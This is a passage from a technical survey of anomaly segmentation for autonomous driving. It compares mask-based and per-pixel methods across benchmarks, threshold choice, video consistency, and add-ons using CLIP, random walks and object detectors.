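Unlike the unsupervised EAM, the supervised versions of EAM and UNO also train on street images from Mapillary Vistas. Grcić and colleagues expected the unsupervised model's smaller training set to hurt its results on SMIYC, where the scenes differ a lot from German streets. EAM's rise from 76.3 to 93.8 on the anomaly track therefore reflects both the pasted objects and the more varied roads.

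The same difference affects the methods trained without real outliers. UNO with generated patches also trains on Mapillary Vistas, so its lead of almost 20 points over the unsupervised EAM does not come only from the outlier class and the generated patches. Training EAM on both street datasets without any pasted material would allow a fairer comparison, but neither the EAM paper nor the UNO paper reports this result for SMIYC.

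Extra street images cannot explain the whole lead over per-pixel methods. RbA and Mask2Anomaly reached 90.9 and 88.7 AP on the anomaly track with Cityscapes as their only street dataset. DenseHybrid reached 78.0, although Nayal and colleagues point out that it fine-tunes on several datasets, including Mapillary Vistas, and selects different models for different benchmarks.

### Better features without masks

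The improvement may instead have come from better image features, with masks being just one way to use them. The best evidence for this is cDNP, a 2022 method by Galesso, Argus and Brox that applies nearest-neighbour search to the features of a transformer. It gives a pixel a high anomaly score when its feature vector is far from even the most similar vectors in the training images. The method does not need a segmenter that produces masks, and *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* classifies it as training-free.

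The UNO paper by Delić and colleagues reports an AP of 88.9 for cDNP on the anomaly track, almost the same as for Mask2Anomaly with outlier supervision. cDNP also beats the unsupervised EAM on the obstacle track (72.7 against 66.9) and, by a very wide margin, on the Lost and Found test. On Road Anomaly, *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* lists cDNP at an AP of 85.6, just above the 85.4 that RbA reached after fine-tuning on pasted objects.

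SAFe's ablation supports the same explanation. Delić and colleagues trained a normalizing flow to estimate how common each feature vector is among the known classes, and compared different frozen backbones. The next table combines these results with those of Grcić and colleagues. All values are averages over Road Anomaly and the two Fishyscapes validation sets, without outlier supervision.

| Backbone | Pre-training | How the method scores a pixel | AP | FPR95 |
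|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | – | Per-pixel classifier | 21.1 | 40.8 |
| Swin-L | ImageNet labels | Feature density | 27.6 | 36.6 |
| Swin-L | – | Masks, EAM | 68.7 | 12.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | Feature density | 51.9 | 17.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | DINOv3 | Feature density | 68.7 | 7.8 |
| ViT-L | DINOv2 | Feature density | 74.3 | 8.8 |
| ViT-L | DINOv3 | Feature density | 77.5 | 3.4 |

A method without masks beats EAM by almost 9 points when it uses DINOv3 features. Pre-training alone makes a large difference, since ConvNeXt-L gains 16.8 points when it is pre-trained with DINOv3 instead of on ImageNet labels. Mask2Anomaly may have benefited similarly from its self-supervised ResNet-50.

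The Swin-L rows show that good features don't fully explain the results of the 2022 and 2023 methods. With this backbone, masks get far better results than a per-pixel classifier or a density estimate. The comparison is imperfect because Grcić and colleagues trained their networks on Cityscapes, while Delić and colleagues kept the backbone frozen. Still, it suggests that an unknown object's features can differ from those of known objects without the object getting a high anomaly score. A mask transformer can turn this difference into low mask values. Nearest-neighbour search and density estimates can use this difference directly if the features already group similar objects together.

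cDNP also falls behind on small obstacles. Its AP of 72.7 on the obstacle track is 15 points below that of the unsupervised RbA. PixOOD's 68.9 on the anomaly track shows that even features from a foundation model do not guarantee a good result on large objects.

Another experiment in *SAFe* tests whether regions help when the features stay the same. Delić and colleagues took the anomaly maps of three methods, used SAM3 to divide each image into regions, and gave every pixel in a region that region's average score. Where regions overlapped, they combined the averages.

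| Method | Regions from SAM3 | Road Anomaly AP | Road Anomaly FPR95 | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | No | 66.4 | 27.9 | 40.6 | 8.9 |
| | Yes | 72.3 | 25.1 | 66.5 | 13.0 |
| SAFe | No | 89.7 | 7.6 | 60.4 | 2.5 |
| | Yes | 92.7 | 7.7 | 77.2 | 6.7 |
| UNO | No | 88.5 | 7.4 | 81.8 | 1.3 |
| | Yes | 88.1 | 9.1 | 88.7 | 2.7 |

Averaging scores within SAM3 regions raises PixOOD's AP on Lost and Found by 25.9 points and SAFe's by 16.8. Both methods score coarse image patches, which blur the outlines of small obstacles, and the regions restore those outlines. UNO already has its own masks, so it gains only 6.9 points on Lost and Found and loses 0.4 on Road Anomaly. FPR95 on Lost and Found gets worse for all three methods. When a region's average is misleading, all of its pixels get the wrong score, including those that the original map scored correctly.

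## Unknown objects that these methods still miss

As with the region averages from SAM3, when a mask transformer gives a region the wrong score, every pixel in it is scored wrongly. If the car query is confident and its mask has high values over a boat, the whole boat looks known, and no scoring formula can distinguish it from a real car. Small obstacles, the choice of threshold and moving from single images to video also cause misses. Outlier supervision helps with some of these problems much more than with others.

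### Objects that resemble a known class

Nayal and colleagues show several objects that RbA misses, apparently with the network fine-tuned on pasted objects. The network classifies tractors and boats as cars or trucks. It also classifies distant animals as pedestrians, which Nayal and colleagues attribute to the animals' legs and the many pedestrians in the training data. A toy car on the road is classified as a car with high confidence.

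A vehicle would still brake for a deer labelled "person", though it might predict the deer's movements badly. An object inside the road mask is more dangerous because the vehicle might not brake for it. For an object inside a wall mask, Mask2Anomaly's refinement mask would also erase any remaining anomaly score, since the refinement is based on the assumption that unknown objects are countable things.

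The toy car's label is arguably correct, but the distance is wrong. A toy 20 cm wide at 5 metres looks as wide as a 1.8-metre car at 45 metres. Nayal and colleagues suggest that telling them apart may require depth or scale. On a flat road, a single image does contain a clue, because the toy's wheels appear nine times as far below the horizon as the distant car's. But ordinary training doesn't require the car query to use this clue, because Cityscapes contains no toy cars for it to reject.

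When an unknown object resembles a known class, a per-pixel classifier often still detects part of it. The side of a boat may look like a car door, but the keel and propeller do not, so those parts get a high anomaly score. A mask transformer learns to group dissimilar parts, because a car's windows, wheels and doors all belong in one mask and the dice loss penalises any gaps. It can therefore extend a car mask from the boat's side to its keel. The mask's class distribution then applies to the whole region, so the keel no longer gets a high anomaly score.

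This grouping also explains why mask-based methods detect other objects so completely, but it doesn't always hold. Nayal and colleagues note that RbA identifies parts of the tractors and boats but cannot mark the whole objects decisively. On the same images, PEBAL segments the boats and tractors but produces more false positives, while DenseHybrid's result is patchy.

A partial detection is very useful when planning only requires knowing that something is there. It also earns some credit in component F1. If a method marks exactly half of an object and nothing else, the sIoU is 0.5, and the object counts as found at 5 of the 11 cut-offs. An object segmented entirely as part of a car counts as missed at all 11.

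On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, Ackermann and Sakaridis found over half of the unknown pixels in masks of known classes, so flagging only the pixels outside those masks would miss over half of them. The scores of Grcić and colleagues do better because they also use the mask's value, but this does not help with the unknown pixels in the second peak of their histogram, which have values as high as those of ordinary road and cars.

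Unsupervised EAM has an FPR95 of 93.9% on the SMIYC anomaly track, which means that detecting 95% of unknown pixels also flags 93.9% of known pixels. The 5% of unknown pixels it still misses have lower anomaly scores than a typical piece of road. At 90% recall, the false positive rate is only 20% and precision is about 42%. At 95% recall, precision drops to 14%, no better than flagging pixels at random.

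Outlier supervision reduces this problem but does not cure it. Grcić and colleagues name look-alikes as the main limitation of EAM and consider training on negative data a successful remedy. FPR95 did fall to 4.1% on the anomaly track, although that network had also trained on Mapillary Vistas. RbA's results, which involve no extra street images, are less encouraging:

| RbA on SMIYC | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | FPR95 |
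|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly track, no outlier data | 56.3 | 41.4 | 15.9 |
| Anomaly track, pasted objects | 55.7 | 52.1 | 11.6 |
| Obstacle track, no outlier data | 47.4 | 56.2 | 3.3 |
| Obstacle track, pasted objects | 58.4 | 58.8 | 0.5 |

On the anomaly track, fine-tuning made the predicted regions more precise but did not improve their coverage of the true objects. Coverage improved by 11 points on the obstacle track, where few objects look like vehicles or people. The benchmark chooses a separate threshold for each submission, which may affect the comparison, but the pattern fits the failures that Nayal and colleagues describe.

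The choice of pasted objects may contribute to these misses. Leaving out COCO images with Cityscapes classes keeps RbA from learning to reject real cars, but it probably also removes many pictures of tractors on streets or horses with riders, which would teach the network the limits of the "car" and "person" classes. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* argues that detection based on confidence scores depends on what the model has learned about the known classes, so it adds knowledge from an outside model.

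### Small and distant obstacles

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a box 30 cm wide and high covers 12 × 12 pixels at a distance of 50 metres. Mask2Former computes its masks at a quarter of the image resolution, so the box takes up 3 × 3 mask cells. A single cell of the coarsest feature map covers seven times the area of the box. At 100 metres, the box is only one and a half mask cells wide. *OoDIS* counts objects as small as 10 pixels, less than one mask cell, because a vehicle needs to detect obstacles early enough to react. In that benchmark, Mask2Anomaly's object AP on Lost and Found is only 23.6, even when an IoU of 0.5 is enough for a match.

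The training loss also gives the road mask little reason to leave out such a box. Take a training crop with 200,000 road pixels and a pasted object of 144 pixels labelled void. If the road mask is perfect except that it also covers the object, its dice loss is

1 − 2 · 200,000 / (200,144 + 200,000) = 0.0004.

For a pasted sofa of 40,000 pixels, the same mistake adds 0.09 to the loss, about 250 times as much as for the small object. Cross-entropy adds little for the small object because only about three of the 12,544 sampled points fall on it if they are spread evenly over a crop of 512 × 1024 pixels.

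This weakness is much more apparent on the hidden test images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found than on the validation images. The table compares the two sets. NFlowJS, DenseHybrid and PEBAL are per-pixel methods.

| Method | Pasted material | AP, validation | AP, test | FPR95, validation | FPR95, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFlowJS | Generated patches | 40.2 | 39.4 | 18.7 | 9.0 |
| DenseHybrid | Real objects | 63.8 | 43.9 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
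| PEBAL | Real objects | 58.8 | 44.2 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Real objects | 69.4 | 46.0 | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| EAM | None | 52.0 | 9.4 | 20.5 | 41.5 |
| EAM | Real objects | 81.5 | 63.5 | 4.2 | 39.2 |
| UNO | Generated patches | 74.5 | 56.4 | 6.9 | 55.1 |
| UNO | Real objects | 81.8 | 74.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

Every method has lower AP on the test images, so these images are probably harder in general. But FPR95 rises sharply only for the two versions of EAM and for UNO with generated patches. For EAM, outlier supervision raised test AP by 54 points but lowered FPR95 by only 2.3. It gave most obstacles the highest anomaly scores, but at least 5% of the obstacle pixels still scored as low as ordinary parts of the scene.

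UNO with real objects does not have this problem, although it uses the same backbone, street images and source of outliers as EAM. This is probably because each pasted object is a separate target. If the query matched to a small box misses it, the dice loss is close to 1, however small the box is. Void labels can only penalise the road mask for covering the box, and that penalty is tiny. Mask2Anomaly's contrastive loss also acts directly on the pasted pixels, which may explain why its FPR95 is low despite a modest AP. Whether outlier supervision solves the problem therefore seems to depend on its form.

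The small size of the anomalies cannot fully explain the difficulty of this test, although Delić and colleagues attribute it to that. Chan and colleagues report that obstacles make up 0.12% of the pixels in both the SMIYC obstacle track and their filtered version of the original Lost and Found data, and that obstacle sizes fall in the same range. Distances vary more in the obstacle track, yet supervised EAM has an FPR95 of 0.5 on it. One difference is that the obstacle track is scored only on the road area, while Fishyscapes also counts buildings, vegetation and other background. Background pixels often get slightly higher anomaly scores than clear road, so they can score higher than a partly hidden obstacle.

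### Choosing a threshold

A vehicle has to turn the anomaly map into a decision, which can be hard even when AP is high. Supervised EAM has an AP of 92.9 on the obstacle track, where inlier pixels outnumber obstacle pixels by more than 300 to 1. At the threshold that catches 95% of the obstacle pixels, it also flags 0.5% of the inlier pixels (its FPR95), or about 17 false pixels for every 10 correct ones.

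AP also ignores the distance between scores. If every unknown pixel scores 0.52 and every inlier 0.50, AP is perfect, but only thresholds between these two values work. A slight change in lighting could shift the scores out of that range. The maximal detection margin (MDM) of Ackermann and Sakaridis measures the width of the usable range. Let A be an anomaly map with values from 0 to 1, B the true mask, d a measure of detection quality and T the lowest acceptable quality. Then

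MDM = the largest y − x such that d(A > z, B) > T for every threshold z from x to y.

In the example, MDM is 0.02. If the unknown pixels scored 0.9 and the inliers 0.1, MDM would be 0.8 and AP would stay the same. Ackermann and Sakaridis use F1 for d and set T to 60% or 70%, based on typical scores on two standard segmentation datasets. The table shows their results on Road Anomaly, with MDM as a percentage of the full range.

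| Method | AP | MDM, F1 above 60% | MDM, F1 above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maskomaly | 70.9 | 67.1 | 35.9 |
| Maskomaly, best anomaly query only | 80.8 | 62.6 | 20.8 |
| Maximized Entropy | 79.7 | 25.2 | 9.2 |
| ObsNet | 54.7 | 5.1 | 0.0 |

Keeping only the best anomaly query raises Maskomaly's AP but shrinks its usable range under the stricter setting by 15.1 points. Tuning the method for AP this way would therefore make it harder to use. ObsNet has no usable range under that setting, even though its AP is far above chance.

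The Maskomaly score is 0.6 times rejection plus 0.4 times acceptance, so the threshold determines which of the two is needed to flag a pixel. Below 0.4, either can flag a pixel by itself. Between 0.4 and 0.6, only rejection can do so, and above 0.6, the method needs both. Ackermann and Sakaridis use a threshold of 0.9 for their example images from the SMIYC test set. If they did not rescale the scores, acceptance must exceed 0.75, so the method cannot detect an object that lies outside every mask, however high its rejection score.

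Masks also make the effect of a threshold more abrupt. Ackermann and Sakaridis found that the precision-recall curves of Maskomaly's separate components are much less smooth than Maximized Entropy's curve, because a small change in the threshold can add an entire region to the detections. A whole deer may appear or vanish when its score shifts slightly, whereas a detection from a per-pixel method tends to grow or shrink gradually.

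MDM is hard to apply to the other mask-based scores, and Ackermann and Sakaridis do not report it for them. MDM requires values from 0 to 1, but RbA ranges from −19 to 0 with the Cityscapes classes, and EAM could in theory reach −100 with 100 queries. If EAM were rescaled by its theoretical limits, a fully claimed pixel and an unclaimed one would differ by about 1% of the range. MDM also pools all images of one dataset, so it does not show whether a threshold chosen on German streets works elsewhere.

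There is little evidence that training on outliers solves the threshold problem. Mask2Anomaly's contrastive loss is designed to push scores close to 0 for known pixels and to at least 0.75 for pasted outlier pixels. This should widen the range of usable thresholds if it also works on real unknown objects. But Maximized Entropy also trains on outliers, taken from COCO images, and its range is less than half as wide as that of Maskomaly, which doesn't train on outliers.

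### From single images to video

A detection that comes and goes between video frames is hard for a vehicle to act on. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) compares methods on four sets of driving videos: Lost and Found and SOS from Germany, LidarSOD from India, and AsRO from China. The first three each have between 1,004 and 2,421 labelled frames, while the new AsRO set has 12,480 frames in 12 long sequences. The benchmark leaves out obstacles smaller than 225 pixels in Lost and Found and SOS, and smaller than 100 pixels in LidarSOD, so it does not cover the hardest cases of the previous kind.

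All the image-based methods use a Mask2Former with a Swin-B backbone trained on Cityscapes. RbA has one decoder layer and the others have nine. Mask2Anomaly, AEM, EAM and RbA also use outlier supervision, each with its own scheme, but max logit does not. M2F-Video is a version of Mask2Former that processes two consecutive frames together. CC-SAM2 adds the known classes to SAM 2, a foundation model for segmenting video.

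| Method | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 | SOS AP | SOS FPR95 | LidarSOD AP | LidarSOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max logit | 10.4 | 36.1 | 74.4 | 21.0 | 1.8 | 26.1 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 15.0 | 22.8 | 64.8 | 25.1 | 2.6 | 46.4 |
| AEM | 7.2 | 92.8 | 71.4 | 64.0 | 4.9 | 31.4 |
| EAM | 7.3 | 93.3 | 71.8 | 64.4 | 5.1 | 30.9 |
| RbA | 43.0 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 7.7 | 2.1 | 86.4 |
| M2F-Video | 60.5 | 27.3 | 57.2 | 15.6 | 1.1 | 54.1 |
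| CC-SAM2 | 57.8 | 6.2 | 79.2 | 3.7 | 14.0 | 25.6 |

RbA is by far the best image-based method on SOS, but its AP on LidarSOD is close to the 0.4 that a random score gets. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* attributes the poor results on LidarSOD to the unfamiliar traffic and layout of Indian roads, and reports even more false alarms at night.

The FPR95 values on Lost and Found may be above 90% simply because children and bicycles still count as unknown objects. Blum and colleagues removed both for Fishyscapes, but the video benchmark lists 37 types of obstacle in the original dataset and does not mention removing these two. If they are still included, a method that correctly recognises them as known classes is penalised for not marking them as unknown.

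AEM uses the same formula as max logit, so comparing the two isolates the effect of fine-tuning with void labels. Fine-tuning raised AP on LidarSOD by about 3 points but lowered it by about 3 on the two German sets, where FPR95 also rose by 43 and 57 points. Grcić and colleagues found the opposite with a larger backbone and more street images. An outlier supervision recipe that works well in one set-up can therefore fail badly in another.

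The benchmark measures stability by video consistency. It takes the pixels that belong to an obstacle in every frame of a sequence and computes the share that the method marks in every frame. A method that marked the whole image would score 100%, so the benchmark computes the same value for the background and takes the harmonic mean of the two, called VC*. The next table lists VC* and component F1.

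| Method | Lost and Found F1 | Lost and Found VC* | SOS F1 | SOS VC* | LidarSOD F1 | LidarSOD VC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max logit | 44.3 | 52.1 | 31.4 | 60.2 | 14.6 | 37.5 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 41.3 | 48.9 | 32.0 | 52.4 | 7.6 | 26.4 |
| AEM | 46.6 | 49.2 | 28.1 | 43.8 | 14.8 | 37.6 |
| EAM | 46.7 | 49.3 | 28.8 | 43.8 | 14.9 | 37.8 |
| RbA | 7.5 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 44.7 | 1.0 | 24.0 |
| M2F-Video | 37.3 | 35.1 | 21.1 | 43.1 | 6.1 | 20.4 |
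| CC-SAM2 | 14.7 | 54.2 | 28.1 | 43.3 | 3.3 | 40.5 |

Outlier supervision does not make detections more stable. Max logit is the only method in the upper part of the table that doesn't use it, yet it has the highest VC* of the image-based methods on Lost and Found and SOS, and is within 0.3 points of the best on LidarSOD. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* concludes that ignoring time leads to inconsistent predictions, but its results on short sequences support this only weakly, since M2F-Video is less consistent than EAM on all three datasets.

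The video-based CC-SAM2 has a clearer advantage on the long AsRO sequences, with a VC* of 8.3, compared with 1.6 for EAM and 0.02 for Mask2Anomaly. Its FPR95 is 3.9, compared with 64.6 for Mask2Anomaly and 99.7 for EAM. All three methods are still very unstable, and none has an AP above 2.2. The obstacles include road poles and tricycles, and their resemblance to the Cityscapes classes "pole" and "bicycle" probably contributes to the poor results.

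The VC* values also depend on the choice of threshold. In the published formulas, the benchmark's maximum softmax score equals max logit plus one, so the two should rank all pixels identically. Yet their AP on SOS is 72.2 and 74.4, so the implementation must differ from the formulas. Their VC* values are much further apart, at 13.3 and 60.2. The energy score has a VC* of exactly zero on all three datasets, despite an AP of 65.9 on SOS. Such large differences between similar scores suggest that a poorly placed threshold, rather than flickering, causes many of the low values. This may also explain why RbA has a component F1 of only 7.5 on SOS, where its AP is 86.2, since it scored 60.9 on the SMIYC server's obstacle track.

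Another weakness of VC* is that it compares fixed positions in the image. SOS has labels for every eighth frame of 25 fps video, so a vehicle at 50 km/h moves 4.4 metres between labelled frames. If the camera from the earlier example is mounted 1.2 metres above the road, a 30 cm box 20 metres away is 30 pixels high, and only about four of those pixel rows still overlap with the box in the next labelled frame. VC* then ignores most of the box, so a detector could miss most of it in one frame without lowering its score. A better test would follow each obstacle through the sequence and count the frames in which the method finds it.

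## Adding evidence from outside the segmenter

A rejection score depends only on what the segmenter learned from its own classes, so several groups have kept a mask method and added a second source of evidence. Zeng and Tomite use similar pixels elsewhere in the same image. MMRAS+, from *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road*, and VL-Anomaly, from *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, compare the image with the names of the known classes. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* makes the same comparison for gaps in the road mask. *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) adds boxes from an object detector. The table gives results on Road Anomaly before and after each addition. Speeds are comparable only within a row because they were measured on different graphics cards.

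| Added evidence | Mask method | AP | FPR95 | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk over similar pixels | RbA | 85.4 → 87.3 | 6.9 → 5.3 | 11.1 → 2.0 |
| Class names, MMRAS+ | Mask2Anomaly | 79.5 → 82.7 | 13.6 → 13.4 | – |
| Class names, VL-Anomaly | Mask2Anomaly | 79.7 → 79.2 | 13.2 → 12.9 | 8.3 → 6.7 |
| Road polygon and class names | Maskomaly | 73.2 → 75.3 | 28.9 → 28.9 | – |
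| Detector boxes, OoDDINO | RbA | 85.4 → 95.2 | 6.9 → 2.1 | 4.6 → 3.5 (with RPL, a per-pixel method) |

### Similar pixels in the same image

The random walk changes the pixel features F just before the network computes its masks, and needs no training. For every pair of positions i and j, Zeng and Tomite compute the cosine similarity c_ij of the two feature vectors and turn it into a weight,

S_ij = exp(c_ij / τ) / Σ_{l≠i} exp(c_il / τ), with τ = 0.01.

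A pixel gives itself no weight. Each step then mixes the features of similar pixels:

F_new = α · S · F_old + (1 − α) · F_original.

With the usual α of 0.99, each step replaces 99% of a pixel's vector with a weighted average of the others. The small τ keeps this from blurring the whole image, because a pixel with similarity 0.95 gets 148 times the weight of one with similarity 0.90. At τ = 0.1 the ratio is only 1.6, and AP on Road Anomaly falls to 31.5, presumably because all pixels move towards the same average.

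Zeng and Tomite illustrate the benefit with a boar on a gravel road. Gravel looks different from the roads in Cityscapes, so a per-pixel method raises false alarms on it. After the random walk, the gravel pixels form a tighter group and the boar's pixels separate from them, except along its outline.

For RbA, the gain is largest in the component scores. Component F1 rises from 46.8 to 58.4 on the SMIYC anomaly track and from 60.9 to 69.9 on the obstacle track, while AP rises by only 1.1 and 1.5 points. Most of the F1 gain comes from more precise predictions. On the anomaly track, mean PPV rises from 52.1 to 61.3, but mean sIoU, which measures how well the method covers the true objects, rises only from 55.7 to 57.0.

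Zeng and Tomite acknowledge that the random walk helps little when the original network is badly wrong, as one would expect, since it adds no knowledge about objects. If a boat's features already resemble those of parked cars, averaging makes them even more similar.

Small obstacles also have few similar pixels to draw on. The main text gives α = 0.99 for all datasets, but for Fishyscapes Lost and Found the supplement lists 0.5 for RbA and 0.1 for Mask2Anomaly, which removes most of the smoothing. RbA's AP on that dataset rises by only 0.4 points.

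The full random walk over one image needs 75 GiB of memory. Zeng and Tomite therefore cut the feature map into four tiles and stop after 20 steps, but this still makes RbA more than five times slower. With 64 tiles and a correction for differences between them, RbA runs at 6.3 frames per second and keeps most of the gain, with an AP of 86.9 and an FPR95 of 5.4.

### A second model for unknowns

Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024), in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, go further and give up masks altogether. Their method, UEM, starts from a per-pixel classifier on frozen DINOv2 features. A small additional network, trained on pasted COCO objects, estimates how well each pixel fits outliers (p_out) and known content in general (p_in). The anomaly score is

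log p_out(x) − log p_in(x) − max_k f_k(x),

where f_k is the classifier's logit for class k.

The last term is the max logit score, so UEM keeps the idea that an unknown pixel should fit no known class, but it drops the queries and the class distribution shared across a region. It also adds positive evidence for an outlier, as UNO does with its outlier class, but for each pixel separately.

The max logit term depends on a questionable step in the derivation. If the classifier uses a softmax, the log of its highest probability is max_k f_k − log Σ_j exp(f_j). Nayal and colleagues drop the second part because it does not affect which class is highest. But dropping it changes how pixels rank against each other, so the published score is no longer the original likelihood ratio. The change may well help, because softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which is necessary for a rejection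 score.

The full score has a higher AP than either kind of evidence alone. On Road Anomaly, the known-class term alone has an AP of 64.8, the outlier estimate alone 88.5 and the full score 92.9. On Lost and Found, the values are 15.0, 63.5 and 79.0. Adding the known-class term to the outlier estimate therefore helps much more for small obstacles, raising AP by 15.5 points on Lost and Found compared with 4.4 on Road Anomaly.

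The next table separates the effect of the score from that of the backbone. All methods use outlier supervision.

| Score | Network | Road Anomaly AP | Road Anomaly FPR95 | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Masks, Swin-B | 85.4 | 6.9 | 70.8 | 6.3 |
| RbA | Per pixel, DINOv2 | 89.4 | 11.0 | 49.8 | 4.6 |
| PEBAL | Per pixel, DINOv2 | 93.0 | 7.1 | 51.1 | 2.9 |
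| UEM | Per pixel, DINOv2 | 92.9 | 9.0 | 79.0 | 1.6 |
| UEM | Per pixel, Swin-B | 65.4 | 28.0 | 43.5 | 18.9 |

On Road Anomaly, DINOv2 explains UEM's lead over RbA, since the older PEBAL score does equally well with the same features. On Lost and Found, UEM's score and training matter, as its AP is 28 points higher than PEBAL's. Without masks, RbA's formula loses 21 points on Lost and Found, despite the stronger backbone. Nayal and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of the one-versus-all behaviour they had designed the formula for. With Swin-B, UEM is far behind the mask-based RbA on both datasets.

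The additional network has 788,000 parameters, less than 1% of the 101 million in the segmenter. It should add little running time, although the paper gives no timings. The backbone requires more computation. It processes windows of 518 × 1036 pixels, so a Lost and Found image needs at least four passes. Because the segmenter stays frozen, its accuracy on the known classes does not change, whereas fine-tuning for PEBAL or RbA reduces it.

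### Names of the known classes

CLIP, the vision-language model behind all three methods here, learned from 400 million image-caption pairs to give an image and its caption similar vectors. It can therefore compare an image region with a phrase such as "a photo of a car" without having trained on car labels.

MMRAS+ converts the names of the Cityscapes classes into CLIP text vectors and compares them with the image features at each position, which gives a second set of class scores. To reduce false alarms on trees and sky, MMRAS+ averages these with Mask2Anomaly's own class scores before computing the anomaly score as 1 − max_k. Averaging the result with the original anomaly score adds only 0.2 points of AP on Road Anomaly.

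On the SMIYC validation images, MMRAS+ has exactly the same AP, FPR95 and area under the ROC curve as max logit on both tracks. That would happen if the text scores had a weight of zero. On Lost and Found, every method in the comparison has an AP below 1.5, although Rai and colleagues reported 69.4 for Mask2Anomaly. That evaluation probably contains an error, so the main evidence that the text helps comes from Road Anomaly.

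VL-Anomaly trains the alignment instead of relying on fixed text. Each class gets 16 learned vectors in front of its name, and a contrastive loss pulls pixel features and queries towards the text vector of the correct class. The anomaly score is

1 − max_k (0.7 · C_k + 0.2 · T_k + 0.1 · I_k),

where C_k is the segmenter's class score, T_k the similarity between the aligned features and the text, and I_k the similarity between the whole image and the text. I_k has the same value at every pixel, so it cannot locate an object. It can only favour classes that appear somewhere in the image. Adding it lowers FPR95 on Lost and Found from 9.2 to 8.4 but slows the method from 7.9 to 6.7 frames per second.

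VL-Anomaly's reported gain on Lost and Found, from an AP of 46.0 to 69.5, is probably an artefact of comparing scores on different sets of images. VL-Anomaly's result comes from the validation images, but the baseline's AP of 46.0 and FPR95 of 4.4 are Mask2Anomaly's scores on the hidden test images. On the validation images, Rai and colleagues reported an AP of 69.4 and an FPR95 of 9.5 for Mask2Anomaly. Compared with those scores, VL-Anomaly raises AP by 0.1 points and lowers FPR95 by 1.1 points.

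The 6.4-point gain on the SMIYC anomaly track is doubtful for the same reason. The baseline is Mask2Anomaly's test result of 88.7, but *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* reports 93.1 for the same method on the validation images. If VL-Anomaly's 95.1 was also measured on those images, the gain is only 2 points. On Road Anomaly, which has no separate test split to cause such a mix-up, AP falls slightly.

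The Maskomaly extension uses CLIP only as a check. After finding gaps in the road mask, it crops each one and compares the crop with 19 prompts, one for each known class. If one class gets a probability above 0.8, the gap counts as a known object. Otherwise, all its pixels get an anomaly score of 0.99.

| Validation images | Maskomaly AP | Extended AP | Maskomaly FPR95 | Extended FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
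| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 17.2 | 67.4 | 35.7 | 11.2 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 53.1 | 65.4 | 40.9 | 31.6 |
| SMIYC obstacle track | 88.5 | 93.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| SMIYC anomaly track | 94.1 | 92.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The improvement is largest for obstacles on the road, where the polygon applies. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from CLIP, because no version uses the polygon alone.

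The CLIP check has the same weakness as a per-pixel softmax. It has to divide all the probability for a picture of a tyre among the 19 known classes, and one of them may exceed 0.8. Adding general prompts such as "an unexpected object on the road" lets CLIP assign probability to those instead. This raises AP on Lost and Found from 67.4 to 75.0, but by at most 0.3 points on the other sets. A toy car would probably still pass as a car, since the cut-out picture no longer shows its size or distance.

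The paper calls this extension lightweight but reports no running time. CLIP has to process every gap in the road mask, including those left by ordinary cars, so the running time should grow with traffic.

### Boxes from an object detector

Nekrasov and colleagues showed with UGainS that a general segmentation model improves pixel scores, with an AP of 80.1 on Lost and Found and 89.0 on Road Anomaly. In OoDDINO, Liu and colleagues later instead used Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions. They fed it three maps from a segmenter (the predicted classes, the softmax entropy and a measure of confidence) and trained it to draw boxes around anomalies.

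The boxes divide the image into two regions. In each, OoDDINO rescales the anomaly score s(x) around the region's mean μ:

s_new(x) = 0.3 + 0.5 / (1 + exp(−(s(x) − μ))).

Two small networks then set one threshold for pixels inside the boxes and another for pixels outside. An object partly assigned to known classes can therefore pass the low threshold inside its box, while a distant tree with a similar score falls below the higher threshold outside.

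The ablation, which uses RPL, shows why two thresholds work better than a strict rule. When Liu and colleagues used the original Grounding DINO and treated every pixel outside its boxes as normal, AP on Road Anomaly fell from 71.6 to 63.3, and FPR95 on the SMIYC obstacle track's validation images rose from 0.1 to 15.3. If the detector missed an object, this rule erased the whole object, much as Mask2Anomaly's refinement mask can. Adaptive thresholds raised AP on Road Anomaly to 76.6, and adding the three additional maps raised it to 87.1.

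With RbA, the results on the hidden test images are mixed:

| SMIYC track | Method | AP | FPR95 | Mean sIoU | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | RbA | 90.9 | 11.6 | 55.7 | 46.8 |
| Anomaly | RbA with OoDDINO | 85.6 | 7.7 | 46.2 | 54.9 |
| Obstacle | RbA | 91.8 | 0.5 | 58.4 | 60.9 |
| Obstacle | RbA with OoDDINO | 94.5 | 0.05 | 73.0 | 89.9 |

On the anomaly track, AP and coverage fall even though there are fewer false alarms. The rescaling may contribute, because a pixel at its region's mean always gets 0.55, whether that region is a deer or a clear sky. The formula therefore removes the difference in level between box and background, and the two thresholds have to restore it.

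Adding the detector to RPL increases the number of parameters from 168 million to 660 million and the operations per image from 32 billion to 411 billion. The time per image grows much less, from about 0.22 to 0.28 seconds. Liu and colleagues suggest processing only selected frames to meet real-time requirements.

### Objects that are anomalous only by their place

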